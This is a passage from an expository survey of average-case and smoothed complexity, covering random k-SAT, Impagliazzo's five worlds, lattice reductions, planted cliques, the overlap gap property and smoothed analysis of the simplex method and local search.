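For large k, the best proven guarantee is far below the threshold. An algorithm by Amin Coja-Oghlan finds solutions in polynomial time up to a ratio of about 2ᵏ ln k / k, according to *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (He, Li and Yang, 2026). The threshold is about 2ᵏ ln 2, so the guarantee covers roughly ln k / (k ln 2) of the satisfiable range, which is 22% for k = 20 and 7% for k = 100, ignoring smaller corrections. Between the two ratios, almost every formula has a solution, but no known algorithm provably finds one in polynomial time.

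When k is large, the guarantee ends close to the ratio at which clusters appear. Many researchers suspect that no efficient algorithm can find solutions beyond that ratio, and proofs show that several classes of algorithms, including a basic form of survey propagation, fail at or before a constant multiple of it. But He and colleagues note that the question is still open for polynomial-time algorithms in general.

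### Formulas that are not random

The threshold describes a probability distribution over formulas, and the ratio of clauses to variables in a single formula may not indicate whether that formula is satisfiable. Zhan points out that a formula containing all eight possible clauses on three variables is unsatisfiable, however many other variables it has. With a million variables and only those eight clauses, the ratio is 0.000008. At the other extreme, a formula can contain every three-variable clause with at least one negated variable. For 100 variables, that makes 11,319 clauses per variable, and setting every variable to false satisfies them all.

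A formula with a low or high ratio of clauses to variables can still be hard. Take a hard formula with 300 variables and 1,278 clauses, a ratio of 4.26. Adding 339 variables that appear in no clause lowers the ratio to 2.0. Adding 20 new variables instead, with all 7,980 clauses on them that contain a negation, raises it to 29. Neither change affects whether the formula is satisfiable. 3-SAT is therefore NP-hard even if we only allow formulas with a ratio of 2, although random formulas with that ratio are almost always easy.

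Random structure can also make a problem easier than its worst case at the same density. An example from He and colleagues is approximately counting the solutions of a k-SAT formula. Under standard assumptions, this is hard for general formulas once each variable can appear in about 2^(k/2) clauses. For random formulas with very large k, algorithms can do it in polynomial time even when variables appear in far more clauses.

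The experiments show that hard formulas need not be contrived, since drawing clauses at random at a clause-to-variable ratio near 4.3 produces many of them. But an engineer can't use these results to predict whether a formula that describes a circuit or a timetable will be hard, because its clauses are not drawn independently and the 4.267 threshold doesn't apply to it.

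## Distributions on which typical instances are hard

The experiments on random 3-SAT tested particular programs on certain kinds of random formula. In the 1980s Leonid Levin, one of the discoverers of NP-completeness, began a general theory of how hard problems are on average. The theory studies *distributional problems*, each of which pairs a problem with a probability distribution over its instances. The same problem may be easy under one distribution and hard under another.

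### What "easy on average" means

Requiring the average running time to be polynomial would make the definition depend on the type of computer. Suppose a program takes n² steps on most inputs of length n and 2ⁿ steps on the remaining fraction 2⁻ⁿ. Its average running time is about n² + 1 steps. On a machine that squares every running time, the rare inputs take 4ⁿ steps, and the average exceeds 2ⁿ.

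Levin avoids this by averaging a small power of the running time. If T(x) is the time on input x, a program is fast on average when, for some ε > 0, the average of T(x)^ε is at most a constant times n. With ε = 1/4, the program above meets this definition on both machines. The definition also implies that, for some constant C, at most a fraction Cn/t^ε of inputs take longer than t steps, so multiplying the time limit t by a fixed factor halves this bound.

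The theory considers only *samplable* distributions, those from which an efficient program can draw instances. Levin found a complete problem for the theory, an artificial one about tilings. If it is easy on average, then so is every NP problem under a broad class of distributions. Impagliazzo and Levin extended this kind of result to all samplable distributions in 1990. Nobody has proved that random 3-SAT is complete in this sense. An ordinary reduction may turn common instances into extremely rare ones, on which an average-case algorithm may fail.

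### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, which differ in which forms of worst-case hardness, average-case hardness and cryptography exist. Nobody has proved which one we live in.

| World | NP problems in the worst case | NP problems on average | One-way functions | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | easy | easy | no | no |
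| Heuristica | hard | easy | no | no |
| Pessiland | hard | some hard | no | no |
| Minicrypt | hard | some hard | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | hard | some hard | yes | yes |

Impagliazzo illustrates his five worlds with a schoolteacher who wants to set Gauss a problem he can't solve, and then show the class the answer. In Algorithmica, Gauss can solve any problem whose answer the class could check. In Heuristica, some problems would defeat Gauss, but finding one takes the teacher about as long as solving it takes Gauss. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily find problems Gauss can't solve, but can't solve them either. In Minicrypt, the teacher can create a hard problem together with its answer. In Cryptomania, the teacher and another pupil can agree on a secret while Gauss listens to every word.

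To create a hard problem with a known answer, the teacher needs a *one-way function* f. A program can compute f in polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert it on random inputs, except with negligible probability. The teacher picks x at random, computes f(x), and asks for an input that produces this value. Multiplying two large random primes is a well-known candidate. Even with small primes, multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is quicker than recovering the two factors from 8,633.

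Public-key encryption requires one-way functions, one-way functions require NP problems that are hard on average, and those require P ≠ NP. These implications are proved, but their converses are all open. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica, but we might still live in Heuristica, where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average.

### The attempt to rule out Heuristica

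The most general progress on Heuristica concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, a class larger than NP. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether a certificate exists. For problems in the hierarchy, the condition to be decided can alternate between "there is" and "for every" a fixed number of times, as in "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a winning move."

In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then each has an algorithm that solves all instances in 2^O(n/log n) steps. This bound is still far from polynomial, but it is smaller than 2^n. For an input of a million bits and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent is about 50,000 instead of a million.

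In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved that closing the rest of this gap is equivalent to a question about compressing data. Their theorem involves two tasks, coarse and fine. Both involve distinguishing strings that a short program can print within t steps from strings that no program of about that length can print even with extra time. The extra time raises the limit to a polynomial in t, such as t², in the coarse task, but adds only a polynomial in the string's length in the fine task. The programs may also call solvers for problems in the hierarchy.

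Problems in the hierarchy are easy on average exactly when the coarse task is easy, and easy in the worst case exactly when the fine task is easy. Ruling out Heuristica for the hierarchy therefore means showing that a fast algorithm for the coarse task implies one for the fine task. Goldberg and colleagues also proved that this can't be shown with techniques that would still work if all programs could consult an arbitrary black box, as many standard techniques would.

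The question is also open for NP itself. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is Fortnow's selection of work by an internal OpenAI model up to 7 October. None of its 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science concerns worst-case to average-case reductions or one-way functions.

### Problems whose random instances are as hard as any

For some problems, a method that solves random instances is enough to solve every instance. One example is the *discrete logarithm* problem. The powers of 2 modulo 11, meaning their remainders after division by 11, are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1, and then the sequence repeats. The problem is to recover the exponent x from the remainder of 2^x.

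Suppose the remainder is 9. We pick a random exponent, say 7, and multiply 9 by 2⁷, which is 7 modulo 11. This gives 63, or 8 modulo 11. Since 8 = 2³, x + 7 equals 3 modulo 10, so x = 6. Whatever the original instance, the random exponent makes the new one equally likely to be any of the ten remainders. With a large prime in place of 11, a method that solved 1% of instances would therefore solve any instance after about 100 attempts on average. The argument works only for a fixed prime, so it doesn't show whether instances are harder for one prime than for another.

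Miklós Ajtai found a more far-reaching connection in 1996. A *lattice* is the regular grid of points formed by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of given vectors. Finding its shortest nonzero vector appears very hard in hundreds of dimensions. In Ajtai's random problem, the input is a table of random numbers modulo q, and the task is to find a combination of the columns, with small whole-number coefficients that are not all zero, that gives zero in every row. If the table has only the row 3, 5, 6 and q is 7, adding all three columns gives 14, which is zero modulo 7. If the table has hundreds of rows, the same combination must give zero in all of them.

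To find short vectors in an arbitrary lattice, Ajtai's method starts with long ones and converts the task into random tables:

1. Pick random points near lattice points, with enough noise that their positions within the cells of the grid are almost uniform.
2. Round each position to one of q steps along each axis, which gives a column of an almost perfectly random table.
3. Solve the random problem for this table. The resulting combination of columns yields a lattice vector shorter than the vectors at the start.
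4. Repeat until the vectors are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible.

In 2005 Oded Regev proved a similar theorem for *learning with errors*, the problem of recovering secret numbers from random linear equations whose results are all slightly wrong. His reduction uses a quantum computer. He also built public-key encryption on this problem, so we live in Cryptomania if approximating short lattice vectors is hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers.

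These theorems do not establish that the worst case is hard. Practical systems often use lattices with extra algebraic structure, for which the matching worst-case problem covers only lattices with that structure. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for some of these structured problems. According to an update by Aaronson, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), the algorithm takes n^O(log n) steps for a lattice of fixed rank, but its running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank.

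Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that general learning with errors apparently remains unbroken. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices for classical or quantum computers. The cryptographers add that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices.

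### Why NP-complete problems lack such a reduction

The lattice problems in these theorems are probably not NP-hard. Dorit Aharonov and Regev proved in 2005 that, for approximation factors above about √n, both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates. If such a problem were NP-hard, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate of unsatisfiability, which few theorists believe.

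Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan found a related obstacle for NP-complete problems, extending a 1993 result by Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow. They considered reductions that decide whether any given formula is satisfiable by asking random questions about some NP problem to a solver that is right on most instances. If such a reduction exists and chooses all its questions before seeing any answers, the polynomial hierarchy collapses, meaning that every problem in it can be stated with at most three alternating "there is" and "for every" quantifiers. Most theorists think this collapse is very unlikely.

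Their proof replaces the solver with an all-powerful but dishonest adviser. The adviser must give a certificate with every "yes", so it can lie only by answering "no" when the truth is "yes". Suppose a checker knows roughly what share of the questions should get a "yes". If the adviser lies often, the checker will notice that there are too few. Occasional lies do no harm, because the reduction tolerates a few wrong answers. The adviser could therefore convince the checker that a formula is unsatisfiable, and this ability collapses the hierarchy. Most of the technical work handles reductions whose questions depend on the formula, since the expected share of "yes" answers then varies too.

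The theorem does not cover reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers. It also does not cover arguments, such as Hirahara's proof, that rely on the solver being an efficient program and not only on its answers.

### Large cliques in random graphs

Without a reduction from the worst case, researchers need other evidence that random instances are hard. Their oldest test case is the clique problem. Computational Complexity gives the example of searching Facebook for 300 people who are all friends with each other, and notes that no known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

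For a random version, Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, imagines a club of n members in which each pair are friends with probability 1/2. A group of x members contains x(x − 1)/2 pairs, so the average number of cliques of size x is

(number of groups of size x) × 2^(−x(x−1)/2).

For 1,000 members, this gives an average of about 17 cliques of size 15 but only 0.03 of size 16, so there is at most a 3% chance of a clique larger than 15. For large n, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n members. That formula gives 20 for n = 1,000, which is too high because it leaves out smaller terms that still matter at this size.

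A greedy search goes through the members in order and adds each one who is friends with everyone already in the group. Once the group has j members, the next candidate fits with probability 2⁻ʲ, so the search needs 2ʲ more candidates on average to find one who fits. Reaching size s therefore takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(s−1) = 2ˢ − 1 candidates on average. Size 9 takes 511 and size 10 takes 1,023, so in a club of 1,000 the search typically stops at 9 or 10. For large n it finds a clique of about log₂ n members, about half the size of the largest clique.

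In 1976 Richard Karp asked whether any polynomial-time algorithm can do better by a fixed percentage, and nobody has found one. Trying all groups of the right size takes n^O(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. In *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets*, Dhawan, Kızıldağ and Maitra (2025) point out that proving no polynomial-time algorithm exists would also prove P ≠ NP. They discuss the equivalent problem of finding groups with no friendships.

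However, P ≠ NP isn't known to imply that Karp's task is hard. It does imply that, for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor n^(1−ε) of the largest clique's size on arbitrary graphs. Approximation is much easier on random graphs, where greedy search comes within a factor of about two.

### Hidden cliques and the √n barrier

Mark Jerrum proposed the *planted clique* problem in 1992 because researchers had repeatedly failed to beat greedy search. Someone generates a random graph, secretly picks k vertices and links them all to each other. The task is to find these vertices, or at least to tell that the graph contains a planted clique.

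Exhaustive search can detect and recover the planted clique once k is somewhat larger than 2 log₂ n, but all known polynomial-time algorithms need k to be at least a constant times √n. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) describes the many attempts to do better.

In a random graph with n = 1,000,000 vertices, an ordinary vertex has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of 500. A vertex in a planted clique of 10,000 has about 5,000 more, or ten standard deviations, so the clique consists of the vertices with the most links. A vertex in a clique of 1,000, which is √n, has only about 500 more, or one standard deviation, and thousands of ordinary vertices have more links than a typical member. Methods that combine information from the whole graph can still find cliques of this size. One that passes messages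 between neighbouring vertices works down to √(n/e), about 607, in roughly n² steps.

Guessing clique members can take us below 607. Suppose we guess s members correctly and keep only the vertices linked to all of them. Each correct guess halves the rest of the graph but leaves the clique almost intact, so the ratio of k to √n grows by a factor of √2. A random set of s vertices lies inside the clique with probability of order n^(−s/2), so we need about n^(s/2) attempts. For any fixed multiple of √n, some polynomial-time algorithm can therefore find a clique of that size, but the exponent in its running time rises as the multiple shrinks.

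Kunisky and Mao lowered these exponents by counting small tree-like patterns of links and non-links. For cliques of size 0.2145√n, or about 215 vertices in the example, the exponent falls from 3.5 to about 2.79. With a million vertices, the algorithm would run about 17,000 times faster if the constant factors were equal. Still, no polynomial-time algorithm is known for cliques whose size grows more slowly than √n.

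The evidence for a real barrier is mainly proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail. Kunisky and Mao note that the proofs for one powerful family, sum-of-squares relaxations, don't quite cover the whole range below √n. Researchers nevertheless assume the planted clique conjecture and have derived from it the hardness of several statistical problems, such as detecting hidden communities in networks. The planted problem is unlikely to be NP-hard. Exhaustive search solves it in n^O(log n) steps, so if it were NP-hard, every NP problem would have an algorithm with a similar running time.

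### The overlap gap property

Researchers have also tried to explain the factor of two in Karp's problem by looking at how the large cliques are arranged. A problem has the *overlap gap property* if any two near-optimal solutions are either close together or far apart. Gamarnik defines this using a quality level and two distances, ν₁ < ν₂, such that no two solutions of at least that quality are between ν₁ and ν₂ apart.

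For cliques, a short calculation finds the gap. Consider pairs of cliques with α log₂ n members each, of which they share β log₂ n. Ignoring smaller terms, the average number of such pairs is n^(f·log₂ n), where

f = 2α − β − α² + β²/2.

The terms 2α − β count the ways to choose the members, and the remaining terms account for the links that must all be present. When α = 1.8, or 90% of the largest size, f is 0.36 for cliques with almost no common members and 0.18 for nearly identical ones, but −0.14 at β = 1. It is negative for all β between about 0.47 and 1.53, so large graphs almost surely contain no pairs with an overlap in that range. A gap appears whenever α exceeds 1 + 1/√2, or about 1.71. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (Mints and Anschuetz, 2026) gives this threshold.

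This gap rules out *stable* algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. Suppose one reliably finds cliques with 1.8 log₂ n members, and changing one link changes at most a fixed number of the clique's members.

1. Start with a random graph and flip a new coin for one pair of vertices at a time, until no old coin flips remain. Run the algorithm on every graph along the way.
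2. Compare each output with the clique from the first graph. At the start, the overlap is the whole clique, 1.8 log₂ n.
3. The last graph is independent of the first. Repeating the calculation for independent graphs gives f = 0.36 − β, so at the end the overlap is at most about 0.36 log₂ n.
4. In between, the overlap changes by at most a fixed number per step. For large n it must therefore land between 0.47 log₂ n and 1.53 log₂ n at some point.
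5. The gap also applies to cliques from two different graphs in the sequence, because new coin flips only make shared members less likely. No such overlap exists, so the algorithm can't exist either.

Using larger sets of cliques instead of pairs extends the argument to every α above 1, just past what greedy search achieves. Gamarnik reports that stable algorithms for finding independent sets in sparse random graphs can reach half the optimum and provably no more. Stable algorithms include many of the best methods for random problems, such as message passing and low-degree polynomials.

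### Easy problems with an overlap gap

Greedy clique search is not stable, because adding or removing one edge at the second vertex it considers may change which vertices it picks from then on. Dhawan and colleagues cite a conjecture that low-degree polynomials can't find even independent sets of size 0.9 log₂ n in these random graphs, although greedy search can. The stable-algorithm argument therefore doesn't cover the best method known for the problem it was meant to explain.

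Researchers have since adapted the argument to *online* algorithms, which process the vertices one at a time and can't revise their decisions. Dhawan and colleagues proved sharp limits for such algorithms on bipartite graphs, where a fixed share of the chosen vertices must come from each side. These limits hold however long the algorithm computes, so they result from its restricted information. An online algorithm with limited access to future edges can beat the threshold, but the one they give takes more than polynomial time.

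Some problems have an overlap gap and are easy anyway. The standard example is random XOR-SAT, whose linear equations can be solved by Gaussian elimination, which is not a stable algorithm. Researchers could treat this as a special case that depends on algebra until 2024, when Shuangping Li and Tselil Schramm proved that finding the shortest path between two points in a sparse random graph also has the overlap gap property. Route-finding programs solve this problem quickly, and Li and Schramm showed that even low-degree polynomials can solve it. An overlap gap is therefore not enough to show that a new problem is hard.

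Typical solutions can be hard to find even when typical instances are easy. The *binary perceptron*, a very simple neural network, has weights that are each +1 or −1 and must satisfy a set of random constraints. Physicists expect almost every solution to be isolated, meaning that it differs from every other solution in at least a constant fraction of the weights, and mathematicians have proved this for a symmetric version. Yet efficient algorithms find solutions when there are up to about 0.1 constraints per weight.

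Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that no stable algorithm finds isolated solutions with probability above about 0.842. If a stable algorithm almost always finds a solution, that solution is almost never isolated. This supports the idea that successful algorithms find solutions in rare, well-connected groups. A survey of typical solutions would miss these groups and make the problem look harder than it is.

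Calculations with methods from physics by Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, indicate that letting the perceptron violate some constraints also raises the density of constraints at which the gap appears. In their experiments, a message-passing algorithm found imperfect solutions beyond the threshold for perfect ones.

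Gamarnik thinks the limits for stable algorithms may well apply to all polynomial-time algorithms on cliques, random k-SAT and similar problems. Decades of failed attempts support this view for those problems, but the shortest-path result shows that the gap alone can't justify it.

### A distribution that makes the average as bad as the worst

All these results depend on the choice of distribution, and in 1992 Ming Li and Paul Vitányi showed how much that choice can matter. They considered the *universal distribution*, which gives each string x a probability of roughly 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros is far more probable than a typical sequence of a million coin flips, because a very short program prints the zeros.

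Li and Vitányi proved that under this distribution, the average running time of any algorithm on inputs of length n is within a constant factor of its worst case. Their proof uses the fact that the slowest input has a short description, because a program given n can run the algorithm on every input of that length and print the first one that takes longest. The program's length, c bits, doesn't depend on n, and the slowest input has a probability of at least about 2⁻ᶜ among inputs of length n. That input alone makes the average at least 2⁻ᶜ times the worst case.

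The simplest version of quicksort, a common sorting method, for example, splits a list into items smaller and larger than the first one, then sorts each part the same way. This takes on the order of n log n steps for a list in random order but n² for a list already in order. Twenty shuffled items are in order with probability 1/20!, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Under the universal distribution, however, an ordered list is among the most likely inputs, because "the numbers from 1 to n" is a short description. Real data are often already in order too, so careful programmers choose the splitting item differently.

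Whether an instance is typical therefore depends on the process that generates instances. Uniformly random inputs almost never have short descriptions, while files and timetables are often highly regular. If the regularity suits the algorithm, real instances may be much easier than random ones, but the theorem shows that inputs with short descriptions can also be the worst ones.

The constant c limits what the theorem implies in practice. If c is 1,000 bits, the theorem guarantees only that the average is at least about 10⁻³⁰¹ times the worst case. For an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps in the worst case, that lower bound is no more than about one step until n exceeds 1,000. The program in the proof finds the slowest input by trying all 2ⁿ inputs, and no algorithm can compute the universal distribution exactly. If P ≠ NP, NP-complete problems are hard on average under this distribution, but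 Heuristica remains possible because its definition covers only distributions that an efficient program can sample.

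## Smoothed analysis: hard inputs under small random changes

A worst-case input may be hard only because its numbers have exactly the right values. In 2001 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed measuring how an algorithm performs when small random changes are made to the worst input. They wanted to explain why the simplex method is fast on almost all the inputs people need to solve, even though it takes exponential time on some others.

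### Linear programming and the simplex method

A *linear program* is the problem of maximizing a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Suppose a workshop earns 3 for each table and 2 for each chair, and can make at most four pieces a day, of which at most three are tables. If it makes x tables and y chairs, the problem is to maximize 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The points that satisfy all four inequalities form a region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). Because the expression is linear, at least one corner gives the largest value. The corners give earnings of 0, 9, 11 and 8, so the workshop earns the most by making three tables and one chair.

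With d variables and n inequalities, the region is a d-dimensional polyhedron with up to n flat sides. The simplex method starts at a corner and moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a higher value. It repeats this until no neighbour is better, and because the region has no dents, that corner is the best overall. In the workshop example, it could go from (0, 0) to (3, 0) to (3, 1). Each move is a *pivot step*, and a *pivot rule* chooses the edge when several lead to higher values.

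Fifty variables that each range from 0 to 1 already give 2⁵⁰ corners. Yet *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that, in decades of practice, the number of pivot steps has been roughly proportional to the problem's dimensions.

### The Klee–Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built linear programs on which the method visits every corner. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, use a version with a fixed number ε between 0 and 1/2. The task is to maximize the last variable, x_d, subject to

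0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, and εx_(j−1) ≤ x_j ≤ 1 − εx_(j−1) for j = 2, …, d.

The region is a slightly tilted cube. Bland's rule takes the first variable in a fixed order whose change leads upwards. For d = 3 and ε = 1/4, it follows this path:

(0, 0, 0) → (1, 1/4, 1/16) → (1, 3/4, 3/16) → (0, 1, 1/4) → (0, 1, 3/4) → (1, 3/4, 13/16) → (1, 1/4, 15/16) → (0, 0, 1)

The last coordinate rises at every step, but the path takes seven steps between two corners that share an edge. The rule works like a binary counter and needs 2ᵈ − 1 steps in d dimensions. With 50 variables, a computer making a million pivot steps a second would need about 36 years.

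A different rule may solve the same program in one step. *U-Examples* (2026) reports experiments on another form of the cube, on which the original rule of George Dantzig, the method's inventor, takes 2ᵈ − 1 steps. For d = 12, that is 4,095 steps, while choosing a random upward edge takes about 20 on average and choosing the steepest edge takes one. Multiplying each inequality by a suitable constant doesn't change the region, but it reduces the count for Dantzig's rule to 2d − 1. For almost every major pivot rule, though, theorists have found other examples that take exponentially many steps.

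In November 2026 OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which stated that a path of polynomial length joins any two corners of a polyhedron. Therefore, no pivot rule can be polynomial in the worst case. The smallest counterexample from the construction has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, so the result has limited practical relevance.

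Linear programming is in P, and algorithms other than the simplex method have solved it in polynomial time since the late 1970s. The number of arithmetic operations they used could still grow with the number of digits in the data. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that OpenAI has found a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, which removes that dependence. The simplex method is therefore a slow algorithm for an easy problem, and its success is not evidence that NP-hard problems are easy in practice.

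### The definition of smoothed complexity

Researchers first tried to explain the method's speed with random linear programs, and in the 1970s and 1980s they proved polynomial bounds on the average number of steps. But real linear programs have recognizable structure that random ones lack. Spielman and Teng combined the two kinds of analysis. An adversary chooses the input, and then random noise changes it slightly. Manthey and Röglin, in *Smoothed Analysis*, write the smoothed running time as

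T(n, σ) = max over inputs X of size n of E[t(X + σY)].

Here t is the running time on a given input, Y is random noise, usually drawn from a normal distribution, E is the average over the noise, and σ sets the strength of the noise. As σ tends to zero, the formula gives the worst case. When σ is very large, the noise outweighs the adversary's choice of input, and the formula gives an average case.

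Theorists scale the linear program so that each inequality's coefficients and right-hand side form a vector of length at most 1, which gives σ a fixed meaning. The noise in an inequality with d variables then has length about σ√d. With 10,000 variables, the noise is larger than the original data once σ exceeds 0.01, so most work concerns smaller values.

An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if T is at most a polynomial in the input size and 1/σ. Hard inputs may still exist, but they must be rare in every neighbourhood. For example, if the average time after noise is at most 1,000 steps around every input, at most 1% of the disturbed versions of any input take more than 100,000 steps. A uniform average over all inputs gives no such guarantee, because it can be low even when a whole region of inputs is hard, and that region may contain the inputs a user needs.

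### Why noise keeps the shadow small

Spielman and Teng analysed the *shadow-vertex* pivot rule. It begins with an objective for which the starting corner is the best and gradually changes it into the real objective. Whenever a different corner becomes the best, the method pivots to that corner.

The polyhedron's projection onto the plane that contains the two objectives is a polygon, called its shadow. The rule's path follows the boundary of this polygon, so it takes at most as many steps as the shadow has corners. An ordinary cube in 50 dimensions has 2⁵⁰ corners, but its shadow has at most 100. Theorists can, however, deform the cube so that every corner becomes a corner of the shadow.

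The turns at a polygon's corners add up to 360 degrees. With 2⁵⁰ corners, the average turn is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ degrees, and if the polygon has a moderate size, its edges are also extremely short on average. Such a shape depends on inequalities that fit together very precisely. After random changes, a corner of the shadow is unlikely to have both very short edges and a very small turn. Most corners must then take up a noticeable part of the perimeter or of the 360 degrees, so there can't be many of them.

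### Improving the bound

Spielman and Teng's theorem gives a running time of order σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶. Their bound on the size of the shadow is much smaller and grows as σ⁻⁶. The larger exponents come from turning an arbitrary linear program into one to which the shadow bound applies. That step replaces σ in the bound with noise of order σ⁵/(d^8.5 n¹⁴), so σ⁻⁶ becomes σ⁻³⁰.

Later work simplified this step and improved the shadow bound. The table gives the main term of each bound and its value, ignoring constant factors, for 100 variables, 1,000 inequalities and σ = 0.001.

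| Work | Corners of the shadow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng, 2004 | σ⁻⁶ d³ n | 10²⁷ |
| Deshpande and Spielman, 2005 | σ⁻² d n² log n | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Vershynin, 2009 | σ⁻⁴ d³ | 10¹⁸ |
| Dadush and Huiberts, 2018 | σ⁻² d² (log n)^(1/2) | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2023 | σ^(−3/2) d^(13/4) (log n)^(7/4) | 3 × 10¹² |
| Bach and Huiberts, 2025 | σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) | 3 × 10⁸ |

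The example values don't fall steadily, because some authors accepted a worse dependence on one quantity to improve another. Roman Vershynin, for instance, reduced the dependence on n to a power of log n, but his bound has a higher power of 1/σ than Deshpande and Spielman's.

The latest improvement, by Bach and Huiberts, lets the algorithm pick one of the two objectives at random, which removes a factor of 1/σ. In earlier proofs the adversary fixed both objectives, and could choose a plane that lined up badly with the polyhedron. Only the noise in the data guarded against this, and relying on it added extra factors of 1/σ to the bounds.

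They also proved a lower bound of order σ^(−1/2) d^(1/2) / (ln(4/σ))^(1/4), so no pivot rule can have a better exponent of σ. A two-dimensional example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the region is almost a disc of radius 1, and its corners stick out by at most η. A straight edge that stays outside the disc has length at most about 2√(2η). For η = 10⁻⁶ this is 0.0028, so walking halfway round takes at least 1,100 steps. Dividing η by 100 multiplies this minimum by ten.

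The lower bound uses about (4/σ)ᵈ inequalities to make a perturbed polyhedron this round, or about 10²⁶ for ten variables and σ = 0.01. The exponent of σ is therefore the best possible for a bound that covers all n, but linear programs of ordinary size might need far fewer steps. The upper bound is also still far above what is observed. In the table's example it gives about 300 million steps, where linear growth would suggest hundreds or a few thousand.

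### Clustering and travelling salesman tours

Smoothed analysis also explains the speed of some local search methods. One is *k-means*, a popular way to group n data points into k clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the worst case, the number of rounds is exponential in k.

The smoothed bound follows from how much the sum of squared distances between points and their centres falls in each round. If the sum starts at P and falls by at least Δ every round, there are at most P/Δ rounds. After noise, the sum is unlikely to fall by only a tiny amount for several rounds in a row, because it is likely that either a centre moves noticeably or a point well away from the boundary between two clusters switches from one to the other. Either change lowers the sum substantially.

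The resulting bound is polynomial but of order n³⁴k³⁴d⁸(log n)⁴/σ⁶. For 1,000 points, the factor n³⁴ alone is 10¹⁰². Manthey and Röglin describe such results as often more qualitative than quantitative.

The *2-opt* method for travelling salesman removes two links from a round trip and reconnects the pieces if that makes the trip shorter. On the 3 km by 4 km rectangle, it can replace the two diagonals of the 16 km trip with two 4 km sides, giving the optimal 14 km trip. On contrived maps, it can make exponentially many improvements before it stops. Small random shifts in the cities' positions make the expected number of improvements polynomial, because most improvements then shorten the trip noticeably.

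The results on the quality of these trips are weaker. In the best smoothed bound in *Smoothed Analysis of Local Search Algorithms* (Manthey, 2015), 2-opt's trips are on average at most of order log(1/σ) times the optimal length, while simple construction methods guarantee a factor of 2. The analysis considers the worst trip at which 2-opt can stop, and such trips often remain after noise is added.

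### Which discrete problems become easy

Noise can make some NP-hard problems easy to solve exactly, which the results on the simplex method and local search do not show. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a profit, and the task is to pack the most profitable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. An algorithm by Nemhauser and Ullmann adds items one at a time and keeps only the *Pareto-optimal* sets. A set is Pareto-optimal if no other set is at least as light and at least as profitable, and strictly better in one respect.

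In an example from Manthey and Röglin, three items have weights 8, 4 and 6 and profits 6, 5 and 4. The algorithm can discard the set containing only the third item, because the second item is both lighter and more profitable. It can also discard the set of the first and third items, which weighs 14 and earns 10, because the first two items weigh 12 and earn 11. Six of the eight sets remain. With a weight limit of 13, the first two items are the best choice.

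If the items have weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with profits equal to the weights, every set is Pareto-optimal and the algorithm has to keep all 2ⁿ. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking studied inputs where the adversary chooses the weights exactly but can specify each profit only as a probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with density at most φ, such as a uniform distribution over a range of length 1/φ. They and their colleagues proved that the expected number of Pareto-optimal sets is at most of order n²φ. For 100 items whose profits each vary over a range of length 0.01, this is about a million, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ sets in all.

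Beier and Vöcking then characterized which problems of this type become easy under noise. Their theorem covers problems in which one assigns whole-number values, such as 0 or 1, to variables to optimize a linear expression. Such a problem has polynomial smoothed complexity exactly when it has a *pseudo-polynomial* algorithm, which may be randomized. Such an algorithm runs in time polynomial in the values of the numbers in the input, but possibly exponential in their number of digits.

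One direction holds because noise usually leaves a clear gap between the best and second-best solutions. The algorithm can then round the numbers to a few digits without changing which solution is best, and a pseudo-polynomial algorithm is fast on such short numbers.

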